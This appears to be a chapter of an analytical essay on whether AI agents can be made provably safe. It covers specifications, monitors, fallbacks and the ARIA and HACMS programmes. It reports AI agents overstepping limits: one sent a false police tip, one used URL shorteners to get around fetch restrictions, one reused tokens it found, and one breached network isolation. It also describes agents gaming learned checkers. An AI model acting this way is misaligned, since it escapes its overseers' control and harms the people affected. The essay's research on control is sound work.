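Programmers broadly agree on what an operating-system kernel should do, so they can read seL4's 4,900-line specification and look for mistakes. To prove that an AI agent is safe, somebody would have to write down what counts as harm, and advocates and sceptics disagree about this more than about anything else. Hatfield-Dodds has called it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Ammann replies that most approaches to AI safety have to turn intentions into some kind of target, and that many people can at least inspect a written specification.

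Who is right depends on the failure. For any proposed rule, it helps to ask in what variables the harm is expressed, whether anyone can observe them, who agreed on the rule, and whether obeying it prevents the harm. The answers for five cases are:

| Rule | Variables | Observable? | Who sets the rule | Does obeying it prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft stay 30 meters apart | Positions | Yes, with some sensor error | Engineers | Yes, if the harm is a collision between these two |
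| A taxiing aircraft stays within 1.5 meters of the centerline | Distance from the line | Yes, but not reliably with the camera under test | Boeing | It prevents leaving the runway, but not hitting something on it |
| A DNA synthesizer makes only approved sequences | Letters of the sequence | Yes, exactly | A biosafety board | Only if everything on the list is harmless |
| A firewall allows only listed connections | Addresses and port numbers | Yes, exactly | The network's owner | Only if the attack needs a blocked connection |
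| An AI agent makes no false report | Meaning and truth | Often not | Nobody had, in the 2026 incident | Mostly, if anyone could check it |

Any collision between two aircraft breaks the rule that they stay at least 30 meters apart, so engineers don't have to list the ways a collision might happen. Likewise, any aircraft that leaves the runway breaks the centerline rule, but an aircraft can follow the centerline and still hit a fuel truck. Engineers can add a rule about trucks, because the number of things an aircraft can hit on a runway is limited and aviation has a long record of accidents to learn from.

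### The firewall and the email agent

A firewall checks each connection against a list of rules about addresses and port numbers, which roughly indicate the type of service. It can do this without error because every packet carries these numbers. But a firewall that allows email also lets through an email containing a stolen password, because its rules don't cover the contents that make the message harmful.

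*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives a similar example. An email agent is allowed to reply to a message only if the sender's address accepts replies. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a permitted reply. It has obeyed the rule, which covers only reading and replying. The paper suggests forbidding everything that the rules don't explicitly allow, so that an agent with permission to read and answer email can do nothing else.

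Such an agent could still put the password in its reply. Another rule in the collection forbids sending out anything derived from a confidential source, but a language model can reword a secret, and it is hard to trace each sentence it writes back to its sources. The cautious solution is to treat everything the agent writes after seeing the password as confidential, but then it can't answer email.

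Other rules for agents work much better. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, a shop's agent tries to refund $127 for an order, and a monitor blocks the payment because the shop's records show that the customer hasn't shipped the goods back. The shop wants to avoid paying for goods it never receives, and its database already has a field that tracks returns. An open-ended agent can therefore have some precise and useful rules, as long as the harm shows up in records that somebody keeps for other reasons.

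### The DNA synthesizer

Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers to make only safe sequences. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harmful uses of a sequence stays below a cautious limit. Dickson took such proposals to mean that a verifier would have to predict what a sequence does to people, and would need a definition of harm that covers every way a sequence could cause it, including new viruses and changes to the DNA of human cells.

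Dickson thinks the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal" cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google scientists' 2024 map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

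If the specification requires all this, Dickson is right that nobody will produce it soon. Omohundro replied that he had never proposed such a specification. In his version, a biosafety board draws up a list of approved sequences, and the proof only has to show that nobody, including a hostile AI system, can get the synthesizer to make anything else. Another critic of Dickson's essay noted that Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a narrower goal, a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

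A list of banned pathogens lets through any new one, while an approved list blocks every new sequence, harmless or not, until the board has considered it. That would slow down laboratories that design new sequences. The board also has to judge what a new sequence might do, a question Dickson thinks no verifier can answer. Omohundro's reply leaves that judgment to people. A proof is still useful because it could stop others from bypassing the board, but it guarantees only that the machine makes nothing outside the list, and the list may contain mistakes.

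Ammann proposes a rule that could assess new sequences without simulating a human body. A virus has to enter human cells to infect a person, so a verifier would pair every protein the virus's genome codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair could let the virus in. The virus would pass if no pair allowed entry. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometers in radius. A virus with 30 proteins and a list of 3,000 surface proteins would give 90,000 pairs, which is a lot of modeling but far less than simulating a body would take.

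This is a sound overapproximation because it treats every virus that could enter a cell as dangerous. Many gene therapies use modified viruses because viruses are good at entering cells, and Ammann accepts that her rule would exclude some of these treatments. She also says that a test based on binding alone would flag many useful drugs. She would therefore allow a flagged fragment if researchers had an antibody that neutralizes it, and refuse it if no antibody could. Clinics would have to be able to make the antibodies, and a large monitoring system would have to look for the threats in genetic samples. She acknowledges that this is too hard at present and offers it partly as an illustration.

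Her proposal answers Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would be enough, since a rule can be cautious without being precise. However, it covers a narrower range of harms. The rule could allow a virus that destroys crops, or one that enters human cells in a way the pairwise models miss.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one case, on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It submitted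 the form with the name and contact fields empty.

The model had not seen anyone, and the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip never reached the police, who later found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the rules Claude had been given. They barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data, or making destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions." A program can recognize most logins and purchases. The ban on destructive submissions might have covered the tip, but whether a false tip is destructive depends on what the police do with it.

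A stricter rule would be "send nothing to outside sites". A program between the agent and the internet could enforce it without interpreting what the agent writes. However, opening a web page also sends a request, and the address in that request can carry text. Cutting the internet connection prevents this entirely. Anthropic has done so for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. An evaluation can perhaps use copies of web pages instead, but an agent that books flights or files reports can't do its job without sending data to outside sites.

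The alternative rule, "make no false report", would let the agent keep doing its job, but nothing in the text shows that the sender saw nobody. A real witness could have sent exactly the same words, and the police would have wanted to read them. A checker would also have to decide whether "I may have information" counts as a claim, and whether readers will assume that "I" is a person. On misinformation, Dickson similarly points out that a developer can't know whether a chatbot's answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, and that even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

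Barke and Murali describe a rule that lies between these two. An agent may act on a belief only if the belief follows from its log, which includes the user's messages and the pages it has read. This replaces truth with evidence, which is easier to observe. Claude's log would have contained no sighting, so the rule would have blocked the tip. A witness's account dictated to the agent would pass because it is in the log, but so would a user's lie. Another AI model would probably still have to judge whether a belief follows from the log.

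### How optimization exploits a proxy

A learned predicate is a yes-or-no question that a trained model answers, such as whether food is rotten or whether a log supports a statement. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that combine logic with such predicates at level 4 of their scale. Barke and Murali call them "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". The right answer can also depend on context. For example, traffic that makes an intersection busy at 2 a.m. may be light for rush hour.

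Suppose a predicate wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 unsupported statements, and that its errors on different wordings are independent. An agent that submits one such statement has a 0.1 percent chance of getting it through. If the agent rewords the statement after each rejection, its chance after n attempts is

1 − 0.999^n,

which is about 63 percent for 1,000 attempts and over 99 percent for 5,000. The agent needs no wish to deceive anyone. If training rewards finished tasks, it will favor whatever wording gets accepted.

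The predicate is a measurable proxy for what people care about. Its error rate of 1 in 1,000 was correct for ordinary statements, but it doesn't apply to statements that an agent has selected because they pass. Designers can limit the number of attempts, and with ten the agent's chance of finding an error is only about 1 percent. But a more capable agent may need fewer attempts because it can predict which wording will pass.

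Rules without learned parts can also be proxies. Anthropic reports that Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. If a tool checks only the address it receives, a short address that redirects to a forbidden page will pass. No such trick works against the 30-meter rule if the measured distance is right, because aircraft 30 meters apart can't collide.

Engineers who assure whole vehicles avoid many proxies by stating requirements for the vehicle instead of the network. For the tip, such a requirement might be that police never investigate a false lead from an AI. This describes the harm directly, but a monitor can't use it, because a wasted investigation may show up in police files weeks later or never. An aircraft's distance from the centerline, by contrast, can be measured from moment to moment and grows before anything bad happens.

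System-level rules work for agents when the relevant total is easy to count. Barke and Murali mention a shopping agent whose purchases are each acceptable but together exceed the user's budget. They also warn that two accurate logs of the same run can lead to different conclusions about whether it broke a rule. For example, when an agent lends a resource to a sub-agent, one log may record the agent's release of the resource before the sub-agent's start, and another may record it after.

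### Specifications that AI drafts and people review

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI expect AI to help draft the many specifications they would need. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reviews how well this works for ordinary programs. Even a simple request can be ambiguous. Removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A formal specification removes the ambiguity, but only the user knows whether it matches what they meant.

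Human review isn't reliable either. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, so a program that always returned an empty list could be proved to meet it. The corrected version requires the result to contain every element the two lists share, and no others.

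An automated test found this mistake. It takes an input whose correct output is known and checks that the specification accepts that output. It then changes the output and counts how many wrong versions the specification rejects. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. Four wrong results might be:

| Wrong result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
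| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects (4 is not in the first list) | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects (2 appears twice) | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects (3 is missing) |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects (2 and 3 are missing) |

The original specification rejects only half of them. Across the evaluation, such tests found three specifications that the reviewers had mislabeled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

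Lahiri also reports that specifications drafted by language models caught one in eight of several hundred bugs from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. In one study, the TiCoder system showed 15 professional developers example outputs on which candidate programs disagreed, and asked which were right. With this help, the developers judged 84 percent of AI-written code correctly, compared with 40 percent without it. Some of these results come from models as old as GPT-4, and newer ones probably write better specifications. But even with TiCoder's help, the developers misjudged about one program in six, and the programs were only small benchmark problems.

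These methods depend on people recognizing a wrong output. Anyone can see that an empty list is the wrong answer, but few people could tell whether a plan to reorganize a national supply chain will cause a shortage in two years. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a draft specification. An AI could, for example, look for harmful plans that the draft would allow and show them to the reviewers, who would tighten the draft. This would probably find many gaps, but it couldn't show that none are left, and the reviewers would have to trust the AI to show them the worst plans it finds.

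### Recoverability instead of safety

Ammann also argues that a gatekeeper may not need a complete definition of safety if it only checks, as in Black-Box Simplex, that the backup controller can still recover. For the false tip, recovery might mean withdrawing it before the police act on it, so a rule that allows only recoverable actions would depend on how quickly the police respond and how soon somebody notices the mistake. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, more than ten weeks after Claude had sent it. Recoverability is a useful substitute for a complete definition of safety when an agent acts inside a computer system, where a program can check that a deleted file has a backup. It is a weaker substitute when the agent tells people something, because a program can't check that a detective will forget a false lead.

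### Deception and power-seeking

Many researchers worry most about AI systems that deceive people or try to gain power. Part of each problem can be expressed as a limit on effects. Barke and Murali's collection includes several limits on power: a sub-agent may not have permissions that its parent lacks, no agent may use a permission after it has been revoked, and spending must stay within a budget. Developers could also limit computing time and the number of copies of the model. All of these limits concern countable events on machines that somebody controls.

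Recent incidents suggest that even simple limits would help. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the same model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The rules "use only credentials issued for this task" and "connect only to the simulated network" are precise, would have forbidden such actions, and don't require a theory of power.

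Limits on resources don't prevent an agent from gaining influence by permitted means, such as giving advice until people depend on it. A limit of nine servers also stops an agent from renting ten whether it needs them for its work or would use them for something else. Engineers can work out how many servers are enough for a narrow task, but for an agent that might receive any task, they have to choose between a generous limit and a less useful agent.

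Some kinds of deception are also easier to specify than others. In a series of case studies, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a human. Storage that allows only additions would prevent agents from altering records, and an automatic list of every changed file would expose a hidden code change. Catching a mislabeled transcript requires knowing the right label. Coaching is hard to specify because it consists of ordinary sentences, each of which may be true.

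People usually call a statement deceptive only if the speaker means to create a false belief. By that definition, the false tip may not have been deceptive. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. Claude's intention would have made no difference to a detective who followed up the tip. A rule about effects would protect the detective without anyone having to determine what the model intended.

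But rules about a system's effects don't cover why it obeys. Suppose two agents have made the same thousand harmless decisions. One cares only about its task, while the other wants something its developers would forbid and expects the gatekeeper to catch it if it tries. Both get the same result under every rule about effects, but they would act differently if they found a gap in the rules, such as an address check that a URL shortener can fool.

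This difference wouldn't matter if the rules covered every harmful effect, and Ammann is consistent in wanting to contain such a system without changing its goals. The refund rule comes close to full coverage for one type of loss. The rules for a general agent will have gaps, and the second agent would look for them.

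## Whether models and fallbacks hold outside engineered settings

The 30-meter rule for two aircraft in formation has almost no gaps, but the proof that the wingman obeys it still depends on equations of motion. In the example so far, the leader in those equations flies straight ahead at a constant speed, whereas a real leader has a pilot who slows down, turns and makes mistakes.

### A human pilot in the lead

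The wingman is closing at 20 meters per second and can slow by 4 meters per second every second. If the leader holds its speed, the wingman can wait until the gap is 80 meters before it brakes, which leaves 30 meters between them once their speeds match. If the model instead allows the lead pilot to slow just as sharply at any moment, from 200 to 150 meters per second, the worst case is that both aircraft start to brake together. They lose speed at the same rate for 12.5 seconds, so the wingman still closes at 20 meters per second and the gap shrinks by 250 meters. It shrinks by another 50 meters while the wingman slows to the leader's new speed. To keep the same 30-meter margin, the wingman must begin to brake at 330 meters.

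That proof covers a pilot who brakes but not one who turns. If the model also let the pilot turn around and fly at the wingman, the two aircraft would have to stay too far apart to fly in formation. Any designer would reasonably exclude this behavior, but the proof would then depend on an assumption about a person. With any sound overapproximation, each behavior the model includes reduces performance, and the guarantee doesn't cover the behaviors the model leaves out.

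Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people much as this example treats the pilot. They note that an accurate and readable model of human behavior would itself be a general AI, so their world model would instead contain a set of possible behaviors for each person. The verifier would have to prove safety for all of those behaviors. The same system could use far more rigorous models of its sensors and machinery.

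Nora Ammann defends this by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That is a poor forecast, but it is enough for the proof if it is true and the equipment tolerates 60 degrees. Unlike an exact simulation, such a model also doesn't require complete measurements of the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe that anyone can produce overapproximations that are both sound (true) and non-vacuous (narrow enough to prove something useful).

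Which of them is right seems to depend on how the model represents people. If the power grid from the earlier example also served a million households, each with a 2-kilowatt kettle, a model that lets every household do as it likes would have to allow for all the kettles running at once. They would draw 2,000 megawatts, but the gas plants, wind farms and battery can supply at most 1,450, so no plan would pass. If the model instead assumes that each household has a 5 percent chance of boiling water at any given moment, independently of the others, the kettles would draw 100 megawatts on average, and the load would almost never differ from that by more than 2 megawatts.

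The second model is very useful but unsound, because households don't act independently. A large share of them can head to the kitchen together at half-time in a televised football match. An engineer who knows the television schedule and has years of consumption records can widen the range for those minutes, and the result may be safe and practical. Ammann's case relies on this kind of averaging. She thinks the approach works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She expects it to work much less well for problems that depend on individual people, unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their behavior.

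An agent that writes to individuals can't rely on averages. One critic challenged Ammann to sketch a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The most cautious model would allow a reader to do anything after any message, including commit a crime after a harmless greeting. Even an agent that sent nothing would fail verification, unless the specification counted only harm that the agent caused. To prove anything, the designer would have to assume that certain messages cannot move readers to certain acts, and no well-tested theory supports that assumption. Hatfield-Dodds's objection seems right here, though Ammann has the stronger argument about the grid.

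One of Ammann's own examples shows how easily a useful model can be confused with a sound one. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the paddle, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. She says this was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. But the approximation has no certified error bound, and the robot didn't need one, because a wrong prediction only loses it a point. A proof about a robot that handles surgical instruments would require a bound on the approximation's error.

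Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial remedy for models that hold only under certain conditions: the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. An aircraft, for example, can keep to the speeds and altitudes at which engineers have tested its equations. This works less well for a powerful AI system because using it may change the conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues say safety engineers should assume it will. A range of human behavior taken from past records could be accurate when engineers write the proof and wrong a year later.

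### Ten steps a second, for an hour

Even a good model will sometimes be wrong, and small error rates add up. The power grid example applied the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)^n, to hourly steps, but a vehicle's controller may make ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. If ε, the highest chance of a model error in each step, is one in a million, the probability that the guarantee holds for an hour is at least

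(1 − 10⁻⁶)^36,000 ≈ e^(−0.036) ≈ 0.965.

The guarantee could therefore fail in as many as 3.5 percent of hours, or about once in 28 hours of operation. Commercial aviation is far stricter. Hobbs and colleagues cite its standard for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one in a billion flight hours. To meet that standard at ten steps a second, the model could be wrong with a probability of at most

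10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴

in each step, which is 36 million times smaller than one in a million. The time the guarantee has to last makes a large difference as well:

| Chance of a model error per step | Highest chance of failure in a minute | In an hour | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 28 | More than 1 in 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
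| 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 42 million |

These are upper limits, because the calculation counts every error in the model as a violation of the specification. Many errors do no harm, so the real risk may be much lower. But the calculation also optimistically assumes that the policy is certain to be safe whenever the model is right, and that the hardware and software behave as specified in the proof. The aviation figure also assigns all of the allowed risk to errors in the model, leaving none for other causes such as engine failure.

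Adding up the risks of 36,000 steps gives a total risk of at most 3.6 percent, even if errors in different steps are not independent. Where ε comes from matters far more than whether the errors are independent.

The earlier rule for self-driving cars applies here too. If a model makes no error in three million steps, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about one in a million. At ten steps a second, that test takes 83 hours. Reaching the same confidence in the aviation figure would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, all under conditions like those in which people later use the system.

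Engineers often calculate such small figures instead. A fault tree, a standard safety engineering tool, combines the failure rates of individual parts, much like the earlier calculation for two pedestrian detectors. Engineers can measure those rates in tests, but nobody can measure a failure rate for the claim that a lead pilot never turns around, or that a reader never acts on a certain kind of message. If an AI system is looking for errors in the model, past error rates are a poor guide to how often it will find one.

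OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, similar to the assurance cases for vehicles, but acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

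Proponents like short guarantees for this reason, but 60 one-minute guarantees in a row carry the same total risk as one for an hour. Shorter periods help only if somebody notices in the meantime that the model has gone wrong and the system can then do something safe.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

A monitor can compare the model's predictions with sensor readings. In the two-aircraft example with a steady leader, a cautious designer allowed for any braking rate from 3 to 5 meters per second squared, so the wingman begins to brake at 97 meters. Suppose a fault has reduced the real rate to 2.5. In steady flight the monitor can't detect the fault, because the wingman isn't braking. One second after braking begins, the closing speed is 17.5 meters per second, above the model's maximum of 17, and the monitor correctly detects that the model is wrong. By then the wingman is already braking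 as hard as it can, and it will come within 17 meters of the leader.

The monitor worked, but the fallback depended on the assumption that had failed. Testing the brakes beforehand would have helped. A more general solution is to give the backup its own, weaker assumptions, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars. The main system follows a full set of driving rules in the situations its designers modeled. Outside those situations, a backup has to meet only a smaller core of safety requirements, and its proof assumes less about the road. Monitors check the main system's assumptions and should switch to the backup before those assumptions fail.

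Sensitive monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that makes ten checks a second, with one false alarm per million checks, will raise one about every 28 hours. That would probably be too often for the F-16 pilots who were expected to switch off their collision-avoidance system after a single false activation. TaxiNet's guard could reject an image and request another, but many systems cannot do this.

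OpenAI trained its models on the assumption that they could not reach the internet. This assumption proved wrong on September 20, 2026, when a frontier AI agent working on a search task used a weakness in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

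One detected incident doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody can count the incidents that a monitor missed. In this incident, most of the delay came after the alarm. The departure was also fairly easy to define, since any contact with an outside server breaks the assumption, and it left a trace on machines the company controls. A change in how people respond to an agent's messages may leave no such trace. Anthropic took weeks to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

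OpenAI also evaluates how easy each model is to monitor. A model that writes out a plan to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Detection therefore depends partly on what the model writes, whereas the wingman's monitor measures speed and distance whatever the controller is doing.

### Circling, cutting power and stopping

Circling is a good fallback for aircraft, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest it as a way to give people time to intervene. A spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit. Both maneuvers need active control, however. Hobbs and colleagues point out that many sets of safe states have no width, so the slightest disturbance pushes the vehicle out. They say the backup controller should therefore be able to steer it back. They also warn that predictions of a recovery may become less accurate the longer the recovery takes.

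Switching off the controller is rarely a safe fallback for a moving machine. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which would be dangerous in traffic with its controller disabled. The car needs a second controller that can bring it to a stop.

A power grid has no equivalent of circling or pulling over, because supply has to match demand at every moment. In the earlier example, a cold spell might shut down two of the three gas plants together. With little wind, the remaining plant, the wind farms and the battery supply 300 + 100 + 300 = 700 megawatts, while demand may reach 1,000, leaving a shortage of 300. Suppose factories can cut their use by 150 megawatts under a prior agreement. The operator still has to cut off another 150 megawatts, perhaps through rotating blackouts, which could themselves kill people during a cold spell. After an hour the battery is empty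 and the shortage grows to 600 megawatts.

The grid's backup thus limits the harm without reaching a safe state. It is still useful, because a planned cut in a few districts is much better than an uncontrolled blackout. But Black-Box Simplex guarantees safety only if a permanently safe plan exists at the start, and the grid has no such plan once two plants are down. A specification for the backup would have to rank bad outcomes, for example by treating a power cut at a hospital as worse than one at an office.

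A software agent, by contrast, is easy to stop because it can't fall out of the sky and can stay off indefinitely. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research workload running the company's models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the output also stops. According to 日本時事新聞, the halt acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. This is a sensible design for a fallback because it doesn't rely on the model's cooperation and a breakdown leads to the safer state.

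At ten actions a second, an agent could still take 350 actions in 35 seconds. In a sealed environment, these actions affect nobody outside, and the halt works almost as well as an aircraft's recovery maneuver. But the 35 seconds start with the decision to intervene, and in the September incident the time before the job stopped was about 250 times as long. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a human decision. This is practical in research because a false alarm wastes only some computing time.

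OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, employee use and public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it believes alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. When employees start using the model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, which OpenAI considers a large change in risk. From then on, the company relies less on isolation and more on alignment, monitoring, and classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions.

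Stopping a deployed agent prevents further messages but doesn't undo those it has already sent. The circuit breakers on US stock exchanges, which Hobbs and colleagues mention as an everyday example of a backup plan, have a similar limit. They halt trading when the S&P 500 falls past certain levels, which gives people time to think but doesn't remove their reasons for selling.

A developer could make messages recoverable by holding each one in an outbox. If monitors detect a problem within 15 minutes and then stop the agent automatically, a 16-minute delay would be enough to catch the message. If people have to decide first, as in September, the delay might have to be about three hours. That could be acceptable for a monthly report, but it would leave an agent that answers customers or negotiates a price of little use. A delay also helps only if the monitor can recognize the harmful message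 while the message is being held.

### When run time assurance is unsuitable

Hobbs and colleagues, who favor run time assurance, write that it is "not a panacea" and can increase the testing and evidence that certification requires. They advise against it where a simple controller would do or where designers can verify the main controller exhaustively. If the system isn't critical to safety or to a mission, the mechanism may be a needless complication. Run time assurance may be appropriate when the system is critical, only a complex or neural controller can perform its task, and nobody can certify that controller by ordinary means.

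A frontier AI agent with access to important systems meets all of these conditions, but that isn't enough to make run time assurance suitable for it. The advice assumes an engineered system with a state that sensors can measure and a backup that can keep that state safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that even for engineered systems, the usual methods for calculating safe sets in advance don't scale well to complex systems and may find only a small part of the safe states.

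Mehmood and colleagues don't consider the need for an accurate model overly burdensome, because conventional control theory requires one too. That is a fair answer for aircraft, since engineers have measured how they fly. It is also reasonable for an agent in a sealed computer system, because its files and connections can be counted and it can simply stop. But once the agent writes to strangers, the relevant state includes what those strangers believe and are about to do, which no sensor measures and no backup controller can restore.

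## Whether the useful target is alignment or secure infrastructure

If nobody can measure what an agent wants or what its readers will do, verification may be more useful for securing the computers the agent runs on and those it might attack, which doesn't require showing that its aims are good. The best evidence for this approach comes from HACMS, DARPA's program to protect vehicles from hackers.

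### An attacker on board

HACMS worked with pairs of vehicles. Its aircraft team tried out methods on a small quadcopter with open-source software, then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. At the start, DARPA gave a red team, professionals who test systems by attacking them, six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They told the quadcopter to ignore its operator while it was flying, crashed the operator's computer and took control. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer had worried more about ensuring somebody could always control the aircraft than about keeping unauthorized people out.

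The aircraft team spent 16 months replacing the quadcopter's software, partly with code in a new programming language that rules out many common errors. The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and most of the original's functions. The team proved three properties of the whole system:

- Its programs never misuse memory, which blocks a large family of attacks.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
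- Every valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The red team got another six weeks and the new source code, and could not break in remotely.

In the harder second phase, the team added an unverified Linux system that ran a camera application, because manufacturers can rarely replace all of a vehicle's software. The verified seL4 kernel kept Linux in a separate partition from the critical software. This time the red team also received administrator rights inside the Linux partition and could run any code there. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but in six weeks they never got out of the partition or disturbed the flight. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

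In the third phase, the team added a geofence, a form of run time assurance that keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. At the final demonstration, malware could not force the helicopter out of that area, whether a maintenance worker loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

The red team's failure alone doesn't show that a better attacker would also fail. But the proved properties hold however skilled the attacker is, so a better attacker would have to exploit one of the many things the proofs don't cover. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct, and jamming can still stop messages from reaching the aircraft. Fisher and colleagues dealt only with programming errors, and they list weak passwords, bad configuration, untrustworthy users and side channels (leaks through such things as timing or power use) as further problems.

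The proofs also don't show that a command is safe to carry out. The third property guarantees that the motors respond to any valid command, even a disastrous one. This limits how much such proofs can protect against AI. An agent confined to the Linux partition, as the red team was, can damage only that partition. But if the agent holds the operator's credentials, the verified software will treat it as the operator. An agent that answers email, edits code or pays bills needs credentials of this kind to do its job.

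### ARIA changes course

ARIA's original plan included a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning research behind its gatekeeper. ARIA set an application deadline of October 1, 2025, and then stopped the competition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on November 28, 2025, David Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the grant was supposed to develop would probably arrive without it. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

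Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as program director, set out the new plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. The program had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. A second reason for the change is that ARIA now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. It will instead try to make society more resilient.

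ARIA says on its program page that rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The planned demonstrations would have shown developers a safer way to offer a powerful model than as a general chatbot. That would reduce risk only if developers were willing to hold back the chatbot. ARIA dropped the second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones run to their scheduled end.

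The replacement is a £20 million call for cybersecurity work. ARIA planned to pay three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify security-critical software, and one red team £2 million to £3 million to attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one week of attacks, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still accepting applications from blue teams.

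Surviving one of these attacks will be weaker evidence than surviving the attacks in HACMS. ARIA's red team has one week per cycle to test every team's system, while the HACMS red team had six. But ARIA's red team can watch the blue teams work throughout the cycle, and ARIA expects it to make heavy use of AI.

ARIA says its "conviction in the vision" is unchanged, and there is a good case that the new plan is a better way to achieve it. Dalrymple argues that AI will change society sooner than he had expected, so the program must have an effect sooner, and that results come faster in software than in physical industries. His leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. Securing those connections helps no matter who built the attacking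 AI, and doesn't require that developer to agree to anything.

But ARIA has also given up a good deal, because its original claim was about powerful AI itself, and most of the new work instead protects other systems from AI that has no gatekeeper. ARIA also says it will keep monitoring how well alignment methods hold up as AI advances, and considering whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The program therefore depends partly on other people's success with alignment.

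"Retreat" seems a fair description of what happened to the political aim. ARIA also canceled the grant that would have developed the machine learning for a gatekeeper, but that doesn't show that gatekeepers don't work. ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement, not a failed experiment.

### Finding flaws, fixing them and ruling them out

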